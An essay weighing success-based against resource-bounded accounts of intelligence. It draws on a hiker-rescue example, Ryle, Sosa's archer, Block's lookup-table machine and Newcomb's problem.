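# What counts as intelligence: reaching the goal or choosing best within one's limits

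## The question, with one worked case

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of intelligence, but most of their definitions tie it to goals. Coelho Mollo (2022) reports in *Intelligent Behaviour* that four features recur in definitions from about a century of work across several sciences: intelligent behaviour suits many circumstances, adjusts when circumstances change, serves the agent's goals, and changes with experience. An agent here is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, an animal or a computer program.

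Success-based accounts measure intelligence by the goals an agent reaches, on one occasion or across many. Resource-bounded accounts measure it by how well the agent does compared with the best its resources allow. The two seem to conflict most clearly over an agent that has little time or knowledge, takes the best option available, and fails.

### The rescue case

A rescue team has three hours to look for a missing hiker, enough to search one valley thoroughly. On the evidence, there is a 30% chance that the hiker is in valley A, a 10% chance that the hiker is in valley B, and a 60% chance that the hiker is somewhere the team cannot reach in time. Three teams each face this situation separately, and in each case the hiker is in B. Team 1 searches A and finds nobody. Team 2 picks B on a whim and finds the hiker. Team 3 is still comparing maps when the time runs out.

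Real search planning is much like this. Training slides from the Alpine Rescue Team's *Search Probability Theory* instruct planners to make their percentages add up to exactly 100 and to include a "Rest of the World" segment, which corresponds to the 60% here. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) calculates the chance of success by multiplying the probability that the missing person is in the area searched by the probability of spotting the person if they are there. The rescue case sets the second probability at 100%, so the chance of success is 30% for A and 10% for B.

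The second number matters a lot in the field. In *Sweep Width Estimation for Ground Search and Rescue*, Koester, Cooper and colleagues (2004) used trials with volunteer searchers to estimate effective sweep width, a single figure for how easy an object is to detect in given surroundings. It ranged from 142 metres for a high-visibility stand-in for an adult in a Virginia forest in winter to 17 metres for a low-visibility one in dense forest in Washington State. If valley A were so overgrown that searchers there would spot the hiker only one time in four, while B was open ground, the chance of finding the hiker would be 7.5% in A and 10% in B, and Team 2 would have picked the better valley on a whim.

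Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do. *Practical Reason*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts it with theoretical reasoning, which on one reading concerns what to believe. All three teams may believe that the hiker is in A with probability 30%, which is a theoretical conclusion in this sense. Sending people into A is a practical conclusion. Team 3 may well have the most accurate beliefs of the three and still have done the worst practical reasoning.

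An agent's budget is the time, computation, information, money or other means it can spend on deciding and acting. Here, deciding and acting share the same three hours, which is why Team 3 fails. A feasible option is one the agent can both find and carry out within its budget. The 60% region is not feasible because nobody can get there. A plan that would take a week of modelling to find is not feasible either, even if it would take only an hour to carry out. In an example from the U.S. Coast Guard document, a planner has drawn up three attainable plans with predicted chances of 40%, 55% and 50%, and should use the one with 55%. There may still be a better plan, using the same searchers and equipment, that the planner has not thought of. That plan was feasible only if the planner had time to come up with it.

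Expected utility is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Score finding the hiker as 1 and not finding the hiker as 0:

- Search A: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0 = 0.30
- Search B: 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.10
- Stay with the maps: 0

When success scores 1 and failure scores 0, expected utility equals the probability of success. With other scores, the two measures can favor different choices. Suppose valley A has a warm hut where a hiker would probably survive the night anyway, so a rescue there is worth only 0.2. Valley B is exposed, and a rescue there is worth 1. Searching A then has an expected utility of 0.06, against 0.10 for B, although a search of A is still three times as likely to end in a rescue. *Bounded Rationality* (Doyle, 1998) describes the ideal of rational choice as maximizing expected utility under complete and consistent preferences, and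 also discusses the rationality of decision makers with limited abilities.

### Four standards

| Standard | Team 1 (searches A) | Team 2 (searches B) | Team 3 (never sets out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-case success | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Success rate of the act, in 100 such cases | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Best feasible option | Yes | No | No |
| Required success rate of 50% | Not met | Not met | Not met |

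Single-case success means reaching the goal on this one occasion, and Team 2 did best by that measure. Few theorists would judge intelligence by it alone. The best-known counterexample comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook (1995). A man sees an old friend across the Champs Elysées, checks that there is no traffic, starts to cross, and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner at 33,000 feet. Russell and Norvig hold that crossing was rational, because rationality concerns expected success given what the agent has perceived. They add that this definition is not only fairer to the man but also practical, because no engineer could build an agent that always does what turns out to be right.

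Ignorance is not always an excuse. Russell and Norvig point out that it does not excuse a pedestrian who never looks for the truck, because looking was possible and took little effort. Likewise, if one phone call would have told Team 1 that the hiker's car was parked at the mouth of B, the best feasible option was to make the call, and marching straight into A was a mistake.

The success rate is the share of a defined set of occasions on which the goal is reached. Over 100 cases with these odds, searching A finds about 30 hikers and searching B about 10, so Team 1 now does better than Team 2. That ranking holds if the set is all cases in which the evidence gave these odds. If the set is instead all cases in which the hiker was in B, searching B always succeeds. Narrowing the set far enough makes the success rate equivalent to single-case success.

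The best feasible option is also A, so a success-based standard, the success rate, agrees here with the resource-bounded one. Standards based on success and on doing one's best therefore don't always conflict. The objection that success can come from luck applies to anyone who ranks Team 2 first because of one rescue, but not to someone who counts rescues per hundred, because that person already prefers Team 1.

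The two standards can rank teams differently when their budgets differ. Suppose Team 4 has a helicopter, searches both valleys in the three hours and finds 40 hikers in 100. Team 5 has the same helicopter but searches only A and finds 30. By success rate, Team 4 ranks above Teams 1 and 5, which tie. If the teams are ranked instead by how close each came to the best it could do, Teams 1 and 4 tie and Team 5 falls behind. Russell and Norvig apply the second standard to rationality. They argue that a pedestrian with radar to detect falling doors, or a steel cage to repel them, would be more successful than the man killed by one, but no more rational. It is much less obvious whether the same holds for intelligence, particularly when the extra equipment is a faster or larger brain.

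The required level of success remains to be set. If acting intelligently takes at least an even chance of success, no team could have done it that day, including Team 1. That verdict is harsh but intelligible, though some may find it absurd on the principle that "ought implies can". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* illustrates the principle with Beth, who cannot lift a ten-ton truck off Abe and so, most people would say, has no duty to. The same entry reports a reply from the philosophers Richard Feldman and Earl Conee that some standards do lie beyond what people can manage. A teacher may set a mark for an "A" that most students cannot reach, and normal people never meet some standards of artistic excellence. Feldman and Conee were defending a view about justified belief, and the entry doubts that their point carries over to action, but their examples still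 show that a standard nobody in the valley could meet is not a contradiction.

The harder problem is where the number comes from. At 50% every team fails; at 25% searching A passes and searching B does not; at 5% both pass. Sosis and Bishop (2013), in *Rationality*, argue against any single cut-off. A gold prospector who is right 30% of the time about where to dig may be doing extremely well, whereas being right 60% of the time about a basketball player's free throws is atrocious if the player makes 90% of them, since one could score 90% by always predicting a hit. Their explanation of the second case gives something away. The 60% is poor because an easy alternative does better. If that is how the level gets set, it follows what is attainable, and the required level turns into a version of the best feasible option. It stays a separate standard only if it comes from somewhere else, such as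 what the hiker needs. (Satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a preset level, also uses a threshold, but as a rule for when to stop looking.)

### Acts, procedures and agents

Calling Team 2's act unintelligent is different from calling the team unintelligent, and the procedure that produced the act can be judged separately from both. The act, searching B, succeeds in 10 cases out of 100. The procedure was to pick on a whim, and if the whim is equally likely to fall on A or B, it succeeds in about 20 cases out of 100 (half of 30 plus half of 10). On another day, the same procedure could lead the team to search A, as Team 1 did.

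Team 3's procedure, something like "compare maps until certain", fails if the team has three hours but might be the best of the procedures if it has three days. A procedure therefore has a success rate only for a given set of cases and a given budget. Many philosophical theories that judge by consequences evaluate procedures rather than single outcomes. Sosis and Bishop describe two of them, reliabilism and pragmatism, which judge reasoning by whether it reliably tends to produce true beliefs or useful ones. Under either theory, one empty valley hardly counts against a team's reasoning.

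Judging the agent requires more than a single kind of task. Coelho Mollo applies the word "intelligent" at this level, to systems that show general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive behaviour "often enough", and excludes one-off successes that luck explains better. On this view Team 2 gets no credit and Team 1 gets little, since one sensible choice is weak evidence of general ability. An act and a procedure can also be good while the credit belongs to someone else. Russell and Norvig imagine a clock whose maker foresaw that its owner would fly to Australia and built in the six-hour correction for the right day. The clock behaves successfully, but the intelligence seems to be its designer's. If a coordinator had handed Team 1 a card reading "search A", one could say much the same of Team 1.

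### "Intelligent" and "rational"

Nearly all the sources so far are about rationality, but the question is about intelligence. In ordinary use, "intelligent" mostly describes a lasting ability, while "rational" mostly describes a particular belief or choice, given what the person knew and wanted. Intelligent people make irrational choices, so the members of Team 3 could be the finest map readers in the country and still have chosen irrationally.

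Psychologists have tried to measure the gap between intelligence and rational thinking. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, define thinking rationally as taking the appropriate action given one's goals and beliefs, and holding beliefs that fit the evidence. They argue that IQ tests leave this out. On a range of tasks in probabilistic and scientific reasoning, they report correlations with intelligence of only about .20 to .35, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Others report higher correlations. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave 331 people several tests of each kind and found a correlation of .54, using a statistical model that removes the measurement error of single tests. Ritchie (2017), reviewing the full-length rationality test that Stanovich's group later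 built, pointed to its correlation of .695 with a short set of IQ-type tests. Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, reported for the news site PsyPost on a study that goes further, suggesting that irrational choices may be just another sign of lower intelligence. The results differ partly because some rely on single short tasks, whose measurement error lowers correlations. The overlap is large, but researchers still dispute how much lies outside it.

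These rationality tests grade a judgement against the evidence, as one would in siding with Team 1 in the rescue case. Stanovich and West use a problem about a virus that infects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it that never misses an infection but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 51 will test positive and one of them will have the virus, so the chance that a randomly chosen person who tests positive is infected is about 2%. That is still the right answer if the person turns out to be infected.

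In AI, "rationality" and "intelligence" have grown closer in meaning for a different reason, which is that researchers took rational action as their working idea of intelligence. Within a few lines, a later edition of *Intelligent Agents* introduces the concept of rationality, proposes using it to build successful agents, and describes those agents as "systems that can reasonably be called intelligent". *Computational rationality* (Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum, 2015) presents an account of rationality under computational limits as a shared paradigm for intelligence in brains and machines. *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017) defines intelligence as bounded optimality, which means running the program that does best among all those a given machine can run. The forum post *What is the difference between rationality and intelligence?* compares common definitions of the two, finds them nearly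 the same, and attributes the existence of two research communities mainly to history.

The borrowing causes confusion because "rational" has more than one meaning. *A General Theory of Intelligence* points out that different assumptions about an agent's knowledge and resources yield different models of rationality, each correct for agents that fit its assumptions. Coelho Mollo, following the biologist Alex Kacelnik, distinguishes rationality as a process from rationality as an outcome. Philosophers and psychologists tend to mean the process, deliberation that leads to a belief, while economists and evolutionary biologists tend to mean the outcome, behaviour that is close to optimal however it was produced. If Team 2's whim had led it to valley A, the team would have been rational in the economist's sense but not in the philosopher's.

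## Arguments from lucky success, unlucky failure and brute force

If someone can succeed without intelligence, as Team 2 did on a whim in the rescue case, success is not enough for intelligence. Nor is it necessary if someone can act intelligently and still fail, as Team 1 did when its valley turned out to be empty. Philosophers have built purer examples of both, though usually to make a point about deliberation, skill or thought rather than intelligence itself.

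### Lucky success

The oldest example comes from Book 6 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle observes that a person can reach the right decision through a false syllogism, an argument whose middle term (the one that links its two premises) is wrong. Suppose a sick person ought to eat chicken, and decides to eat it in the belief that red meat is wholesome and chicken is red meat. This person makes the correct decision by bad reasoning. Aristotle does not count this as good deliberation, because deliberation is not good "unless the grounds also be right" (in another translation, *Of deliberation*).

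Aristotle sets two further conditions for deliberating well. The first is that the goal must be good, so a clever but bad man who calculates correctly and gets what he was after has not deliberated well, because what he gained is a great evil. Modern accounts of intelligence mostly drop this requirement and take the agent's goals as given. The second is that deliberation must not take too long. Someone who reaches the right answer slowly, when another person would have reached it quickly, falls short of excellence, so Aristotle's standard already included a limit on resources.

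Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, distinguishes intelligence from luck by what else a person can do. Suppose a drunk at a chessboard makes the one move that wrecks his opponent's plan. The spectators call it luck if most of his other moves are illegal or pointless and he would be unlikely to find the move again in the same position. A soldier who hits the bull's-eye through skill can get on or near it again when the wind picks up or the range changes. Ryle does not think the soldier has to make a silent calculation just before the shot for the hit to count as skill.

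Ryle's examples of the drunk and the soldier therefore count against judging intelligence by a single success, but not by the success rate. Ryle detects luck by observing more attempts under more varied conditions, which amounts to measuring a success rate.

Drill is a harder problem for judging intelligence by success rate, because it produces reliable success. A well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but Ryle says we reserve the word "intelligent" for whoever trained it. The seal's success rate may be close to 100%, and its weakness would show only if the trainer altered the act. Ryle explains that in mere habit each performance copies the last, whereas in an intelligent practice the performer adjusts each performance in light of earlier ones and is still learning. A defender of success rates can accept this and require that the tests include unfamiliar situations, but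 that concedes that a high success rate on a fixed task is not strong evidence of intelligence.

A success rate can also be high for reasons that have little to do with the agent. Guan, in the student thesis *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, quotes an example from the philosopher Philipp Koralus in which a person in a persistent vegetative state owns a house in an up-and-coming neighbourhood, and their net worth grows faster than a talented entrepreneur's. Guan then replaces the patient, whose inaction arguably leaves no performance to grade, with Mary, who knows nothing about investment and keeps her house because she believes that the things she loves go up in value. Mary does act, and her net worth still grows faster than the entrepreneur's.

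Guan thinks the best reply is to grade agents over many kinds of task instead of grading single acts. The patient then fails because he or she can do nothing else well, whereas Mary may do well enough over her whole life to count as an intelligent agent, whatever her reasons for keeping the house. But this reply leaves open whether keeping the house was an intelligent thing to do.

### Unlucky failure

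The standard example of skill without success is an archer described by the philosopher Ernest Sosa in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007). Sosa calls a shot accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it manifests the archer's skill, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. A skilful shot that a gust of wind blows wide is adroit but not accurate. If a second gust blows the arrow back on target, the shot is accurate and adroit but still not apt, because the hit depends too much on the wind.

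The first gust alone shows that a skilful or intelligent act can miss its goal. Skill still depends on success, though, because for Sosa a competence is a disposition to succeed reliably enough when one tries in suitable conditions, so an archer who missed every shot in still air would have no skill.

This archer also differs from an agent who faces poor odds from the start. The archer would normally have hit, but someone who misses a shot with a 10% chance of success can hardly blame bad luck and needs a different excuse. Sosa supplies one in *Knowing Full Well* (2011), where the archer becomes a hunter who has to choose which shots to take. A hunter may make an absurdly long shot through sheer skill and still have been foolish to try it, or may choose a shot well and miss. In Sosa's account, a shot is well chosen if it takes an appropriate risk and the choice manifests the hunter's competence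 in judging risks.

Whether a low-odds risk is appropriate depends on the alternatives and the consequences of a miss. Say the hunter hits a deer at this distance 20% of the time. If the hunter could creep closer, with a 20% chance of scaring the deer off and a 70% chance of hitting it if it stays, the overall chance would be 56%, so shooting now would be a mistake. If the deer is about to vanish into the forest for good and there are plenty of arrows, shooting now is plainly right. If this is the last arrow and there is a bear nearby, shooting now is probably wrong. The chance of a hit from this distance is 20% in all three cases, and the factors that change are exactly the ones used to judge a choice under a resource-bounded account. The choice of shot, rather than the gust of wind, seems to me the strongest support that the archer example gives to such an account.

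In some skills, even the best performers fail more often than they succeed. Ted Williams batted .406 for the Boston Red Sox in 1941, one of the most celebrated seasons in baseball, but failed to get a hit in about six of every ten official at-bats. No major-league player has a career average as high as .400. If skill required a success rate of at least 50%, baseball would have no skilled hitters.

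The batting example, however, supports resource-bounded accounts less than it first appears to. Like the gold prospector's record, it shows that the required success rate should depend on the difficulty of the task, which we judge by how well other people do against the same pitching. It does not show that the standard should also depend on the individual's limits, since a player who bats .150 is a weak hitter even if his slow reflexes keep him from doing any better.

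The philosopher Romy Jaster develops a general theory along these lines, the "success view", in *Agents' Abilities* (2020). On this view, an agent has the ability to do something if the agent does it in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations in which the agent intends to. The context determines which situations are relevant and what proportion is sufficient, so a 30% success rate may be enough for batting but far too low for tying shoelaces. Because the proportion covers possible situations, not just the actual one, a single failure doesn't show that the agent lacks the ability, and a single success does little to show that the agent has it.

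Jaster's theory also distinguishes between having an ability in general and having it here and now, depending on how much of the present situation one holds fixed. An archer in a gale keeps the general ability to hit the target but may be unable to hit it today. The theory therefore allows for unlucky failure while still defining ability by success. However, it is about what agents can do and leaves open whether a particular attempt was worth making.

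Nobody can observe every possible situation, so any judgment of ability rests on a sample. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculates how quickly luck becomes an unlikely explanation as the sample grows. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Monkeys hitting keys at random could in principle pass it once. Suppose that having a general capacity means responding correctly to at least half of all possible inputs. The probability that a candidate without the capacity would get more than three quarters of a random sample of k inputs right is below e^(−k/16). That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 inputs and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. The calculation assumes that the tester draws inputs at random from the whole range the capacity is supposed to cover. The seal's trainer, for example, does not do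 this.

### Brute force

Repeated and varied trials can rule out luck and rote practice as explanations for success. But Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would succeed on every trial, however varied, and still not think.

Block imagines programmers recording every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one party's contributions are sensible. The number is vast but finite. The programmers might select these conversations by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. After the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on for the hour. It can respond sensibly to anything the judge might type, yet Block holds that it has "the intelligence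 of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it displays is its programmers'.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He allows that Martians who thought in a completely different way from us could be fully intelligent. He also thinks a program that could learn and solve problems would have some intelligence of its own. But when the lookup machine makes a clever pun, it displays only the intelligence of the team member who thought of the pun and wrote it down.

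Block makes the same point on a smaller scale with a chess player, Jones, who uses a method from a comic book. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other, and copies each one's moves against the other. In effect the grandmasters are playing each other, so Jones must either win one game and lose one or draw both. Jones therefore scores 50% against grandmasters every time.

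These examples count against using the success rate to measure intelligence, even when the rate covers all possible inputs. The most common reply concerns size. Block himself supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation takes about 100 of them. That gives 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) estimates the longest Turing test that a memorizing machine could pass. At 200 words a minute and a conservative 5 bits of information per word, conversation carries about 17 bits a second, so each additional second multiplies the number of possible conversations by roughly 100,000. Even if the machine's memory filled the universe and held one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10^−35 metres on a side, it would run out of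 room after 37 seconds of conversation. Making the universe ten times wider would add about half a second. Accounting for the time signals need to cross the memory lowers the limit to 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density would last less than six seconds.

Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), replaces conversation with arithmetic, where the alternative to a table is easier to see. A person who cannot add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has a chapter for every possible first number, a section for every possible second number, and so on for twenty levels, the last of which gives the sum for the person to copy out. A person using Book A is not adding. But the book would need 10^200 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, which Levesque puts at about 10^100 (a more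 usual estimate is 10^80). Book B is a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table of sums of single digits and instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque argues that anyone who memorises Book B has learned to add, whether or not they realise it.

A person with Book B could easily extend its method to longer lists, whereas Book A is useless for any sum it doesn't contain. This separates the two books better than the size of the table does. Levesque also considers a device that stores the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers, 10^20 of them, which he thought was at the limit of what anyone could build. Someone who used it to work down a list of twenty numbers, carrying as needed, would still be adding, in a very large base, but someone who only looked up one pair would not. Perfect performance on a task small enough to memorise may therefore show only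 a good memory.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that no theorem about what computers can compute in principle rules out the table, because it is finite, but that its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. If a compact program passed the test, explaining how it did so would require crediting it with representations of abstract concepts and with abilities to learn and reason. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting because it suggests that, of two programs with identical behaviour, the compact one could have a mind and the exponentially large one could not. However, he is reluctant to take a position on such a weighty question.

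Block anticipated the objection about the table's size. He was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, so a logically possible counterexample is enough. One could amend the claim to require that the machine avoid an exponential explosion of search, which the AI pioneers Newell and Simon regarded as the task of intelligence. Block answers that anyone who makes this amendment has accepted his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also finds the requirement ambiguous. Some compact version of his table might meet it if postponing the explosion for long enough is sufficient, but if a machine must avoid the explosion altogether, human beings might not meet it either.

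Shieber grants that a table of answers could conceivably pass the test, so passing does not logically entail intelligence. He defends the extra condition as a precise way to rule out memorised answers, and argues that a sufficiently long test shows that a machine meets it, given very weak assumptions about physics. His position is compatible with Block's, since Block is right that good behaviour cannot be the definition of intelligence even though, as Shieber correctly argues, a table of answers could not explain much of that behaviour in this universe.

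Not everyone shares the intuition about the toaster. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that the table need not come from a team of writers. An automatic process could take a program that models a human mind and compute all its responses in advance, much as programmers precompute results to speed up software. Anyone who would call the original program intelligent should then hesitate to deny that the table is. Savova and Peshkin (2007), in *Is the Turing Test Good Enough?*, argue, according to Levesque, that nobody could fix sensible answers in advance because they depend on a changing natural and social environment. To avoid this problem, Block had suggested simulating an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has missed the last twenty-five years of news.

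The replies about size bring resources back into the concept of intelligence, but only by limiting the resources an agent may use and treating success within that limit as evidence of thought. A resource-bounded account also gives credit to an agent that does its best within the limit but fails. The lookup table never fails, so the dispute over it cannot settle whether such an agent deserves credit.

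### High performance and intelligent behaviour

Coelho Mollo tries to give a purely behavioural account of intelligence in which high performance alone is not enough. He describes each of his four features (generality, flexibility, goal-directedness and adaptivity) as a way of behaving appropriately. He sets no conditions on inner workings, so that the account will not favour one species, living things over machines, or one kind of mechanism.

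This excludes much excellent performance. Coelho Mollo's examples are the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo. He is willing to call them rational within their games, because they choose winning moves, but not intelligent, because they do nothing else. For the same reason, the seal would not count as intelligent. Mary's profit on the house would do little to show that she is intelligent, because one good result from a bad rule is no evidence of general or flexible behaviour.

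Block's table is harder to exclude on behavioural grounds, and Coelho Mollo does not try. He offers scientists a working characterisation, not a definition, and expects it to fail in contrived cases. Since the table is physically impossible, he thinks it does not undermine a characterisation meant for real animals and machines and realistic future ones. This is a reasonable defence of the characterisation, but it does not answer Block's conceptual point.

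This account depends mainly on the word "appropriate", which does not mean "successful". Searching the more likely valley is appropriate even when that valley is empty. Coelho Mollo also says that one can judge a system's flexibility and generality only in light of its needs, its bodily capacities and the possibilities open to it. To that extent the account allows for a system's limits, but it does not require the system to do the best possible within them. He deliberately leaves "often enough" vague, and would set the threshold by whether calling a system intelligent helps to explain what it does.

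Such a requirement would also face counterexamples. Guan describes Peter, who has to find the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 3 cm and 4 cm. Peter has never heard of Pythagoras' theorem, so he draws the triangle carefully and measures the side, which takes a while. After someone teaches him the theorem, he can solve the same problem in under ten seconds. His brain is practically the same before and after the lesson, so it could have run the faster method all along. Peter's first attempt was poor compared with the best his brain could have done, yet drawing the triangle was a fairly intelligent idea.

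The example works against a standard that counts only the hardware as a limit. If Peter's ignorance is also a limit, he could not have found the theorem in the time, so it was not a feasible option and drawing may well have been his best one. Guan objects that anyone who gives this reply must then explain what knowledge and ignorance are in a machine. Koralus, whom Guan also quotes, makes a broader point that holds whether or not ignorance counts as a limit. Almost any adult could do at least slightly better, by their own lights, by thinking some things through a little more, without giving up anything notable. If acting intelligently required the best feasible option, hardly anyone would ever manage it, so a resource-bounded account has to treat closeness to that option as a matter of degree.

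## The argument that reasoning well means winning

Defenders of success-based accounts can judge general methods of getting from what one knows and wants to a choice, rather than single cases. They therefore don't have to give Team 2 credit for its lucky find. A method that reliably leaves its users worse off than another method would is a bad one, however sensible each of its steps looks. This is the best argument for tying good practical reasoning to success, and philosophers have tested it mainly on a puzzle about two boxes.

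### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced the puzzle to philosophers in a 1969 essay, according to Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Some time earlier, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to one-box, and otherwise left the box empty. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. The average winnings are then:

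- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

With these prizes, one-boxers do better on average whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

The case for two-boxing is that the predictor has already acted, so nothing the player does now can change what is in the opaque box. If the million is there, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both brings $1,000 instead of nothing. Either way, the player ends up $1,000 richer by taking both.

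Causal decision theory rates an option by what it would cause, and recommends two-boxing. Evidential decision theory rates an option by the results a person should expect on learning that they had chosen it. It recommends one-boxing, because choosing one box is excellent evidence that the million is there.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers like to ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. The philosopher David Lewis (1981), a two-boxer, replies in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because there was no million to be had when they chose. He says they are poor because "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

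Lewis would have liked to show that rational people could end up poorer in this way on anyone's understanding of "rational". He imagines the predictor announcing that it will now leave the million for people who make whichever choice evidential decision theory condemns. But once a player believes the announcement, making that choice becomes good evidence of a million, so evidential decision theory recommends it. The story is impossible because the theory would have to both recommend and condemn the same choice. Lewis calls the result a standoff, because one-boxers can go on treating the two-boxers' poverty as a sign of error and two-boxers can go on denying that it is one.

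In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who writes about rationality, argues that the predictor does not favour irrational people, because it pays everyone it expects to one-box, whatever their reason. A being that paid only people who always picked the alphabetically last option, and refused to pay anyone who reached the same choice another way, would be rewarding a way of thinking. Yudkowsky also argues that people should not claim to be more rational than someone whose choice they envy, because they are free to make that choice themselves.

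He also quotes the best answer to this, from the philosopher James Joyce. Rachel, who took both boxes, can admit she wishes she were more like Irene, who took one. She wants the options Irene had, because Irene had a million dollars in front of her. Rachel can still think Irene was foolish to leave the extra thousand behind.

Both sides can accept that a disposition to one-box is worth having. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. He adds that such a commitment turns one's later self into an automaton that carries out the plan and no longer decides anything. The two sides disagree about whether a choice is rational because it comes from a disposition that pays, and comparing the winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers cannot settle that.

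Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* is a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer. Chloe, the two-boxer, eventually proposes judging reasoning by the wealth people create with their choices rather than the wealth they end up with, since an heir with a vast fortune may be a poor investor. In the 99% version of the game, one-boxers have an average of $991,000 in front of them and take $990,000 of it, while two-boxers have an average of $11,000 and take all of it. Chloe's standard resembles a resource-bounded one because it measures people against what was available to them.

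It has an awkward consequence, which Erica, the one-boxer, illustrates with two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor, now 90% reliable, expected the player to take Y, and is otherwise empty. People who take Y get $20 every time, while people who take X get $10 on average. Chloe still recommends X, because someone who takes X passes up only $10 on average, while someone who takes Y passes up $70, since the envelope they leave behind holds $90 on average. She accepts that following her advice will halve people's average income. Her position is consistent, but it is hard to accept for people who wanted a method in order to make money.

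According to *Richness and rationality*, a paper in *Synthese*, some philosophers think the taunt decisively undermines causal decision theory, while others, including Lewis, think it leaves the question open. The paper supports Lewis's view, arguing that the taunt ends in deadlock and that a more recent version does not break the deadlock. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes the wider debate as ongoing.

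### Testing methods like medicines

The disagreement may be about what to vary when testing a decision theory. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist who tests a drug by varying the treatment and holding everything else fixed. In Newcomb's problem, one could vary the act while holding the contents of the boxes fixed, and two-boxing would come out $1,000 ahead. Or one could vary the method by which people decide. The contents of the boxes would then change too, because the predictor responds to the kind of decision-maker it faces, and methods that recommend one-boxing would do much better.

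Greene favours varying the method, and calls theories chosen in this way "success-first". Bad luck, false beliefs and lack of ability can keep people from their goals, but it would be odd for rationality to be one more obstacle. So we should hold ability, belief and luck equal and see whose way of deciding does best. The rewards must also depend on what people choose or are likely to choose, not on the theory they hold. If a demon killed everyone who believed in causal decision theory, that would not be evidence against the theory, just as poisoning everyone who took a flu drug would not show that the drug had failed.

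Greene reads Lewis as saying only that the predictor rewards a choice that Lewis considers irrational. Some readers take Lewis to mean instead that the predictor rewards people for being irrational. Greene rejects that claim, because the predictor rewards people for being likely to one-box, and a predictor that looked for irrationality would create a very different problem. According to Greene, anyone who judges rationality by acts can say that the predictor rewards an irrational choice, but should then accept that rational people sometimes end up worse off.

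On success-first theories, how good a method is depends on the success it causes, which can differ from the success rate of the people who use it. These theories therefore do not imply that we should always copy successful people. Greene gives the example of Susan, who enjoys smoking and believes that it is correlated with lung cancer only because some underlying condition causes both. Non-smokers in Susan's world get less cancer, but giving up smoking, or adopting a method that required it, would deprive her of the pleasure without protecting her.

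Finding a method that wins everywhere is harder than describing the test. If both boxes are transparent, evidential decision theory also recommends taking both, since the player can see whether the million is there. Its followers then tend to end up as poor as everyone else who takes both. Greene examines several theories that were meant to do better:

- David Gauthier's theory tells people to follow the plan that would have been best at some earlier time, but it does not say which time.
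- Edward McClennen's tells people to stick to resolutions they have actually made, which is no use to a player who first hears of the game after the prediction.
- Christopher Meacham's tells people to do what they would have bound themselves to do before they had any evidence. But the best commitment then depends on how likely it is that the prediction still lies ahead, and it is unclear how anyone without evidence could estimate that.

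None of these fully satisfies Greene, so the success-first approach is better developed as a way of judging methods than as a method.

### What "winning" does not promise

Yudkowsky put the general idea more bluntly, writing that rational agents should win. He later suggested the slogan "rationality is systematized winning", after readers took the original wording as a promise that anyone who called themselves a rationalist would get whatever they wanted without effort. He had meant it as a warning that people who keep losing should not console themselves with how reasonable they were. If supposedly irrational competitors beat them systematically and predictably, they should reconsider what they count as rational.

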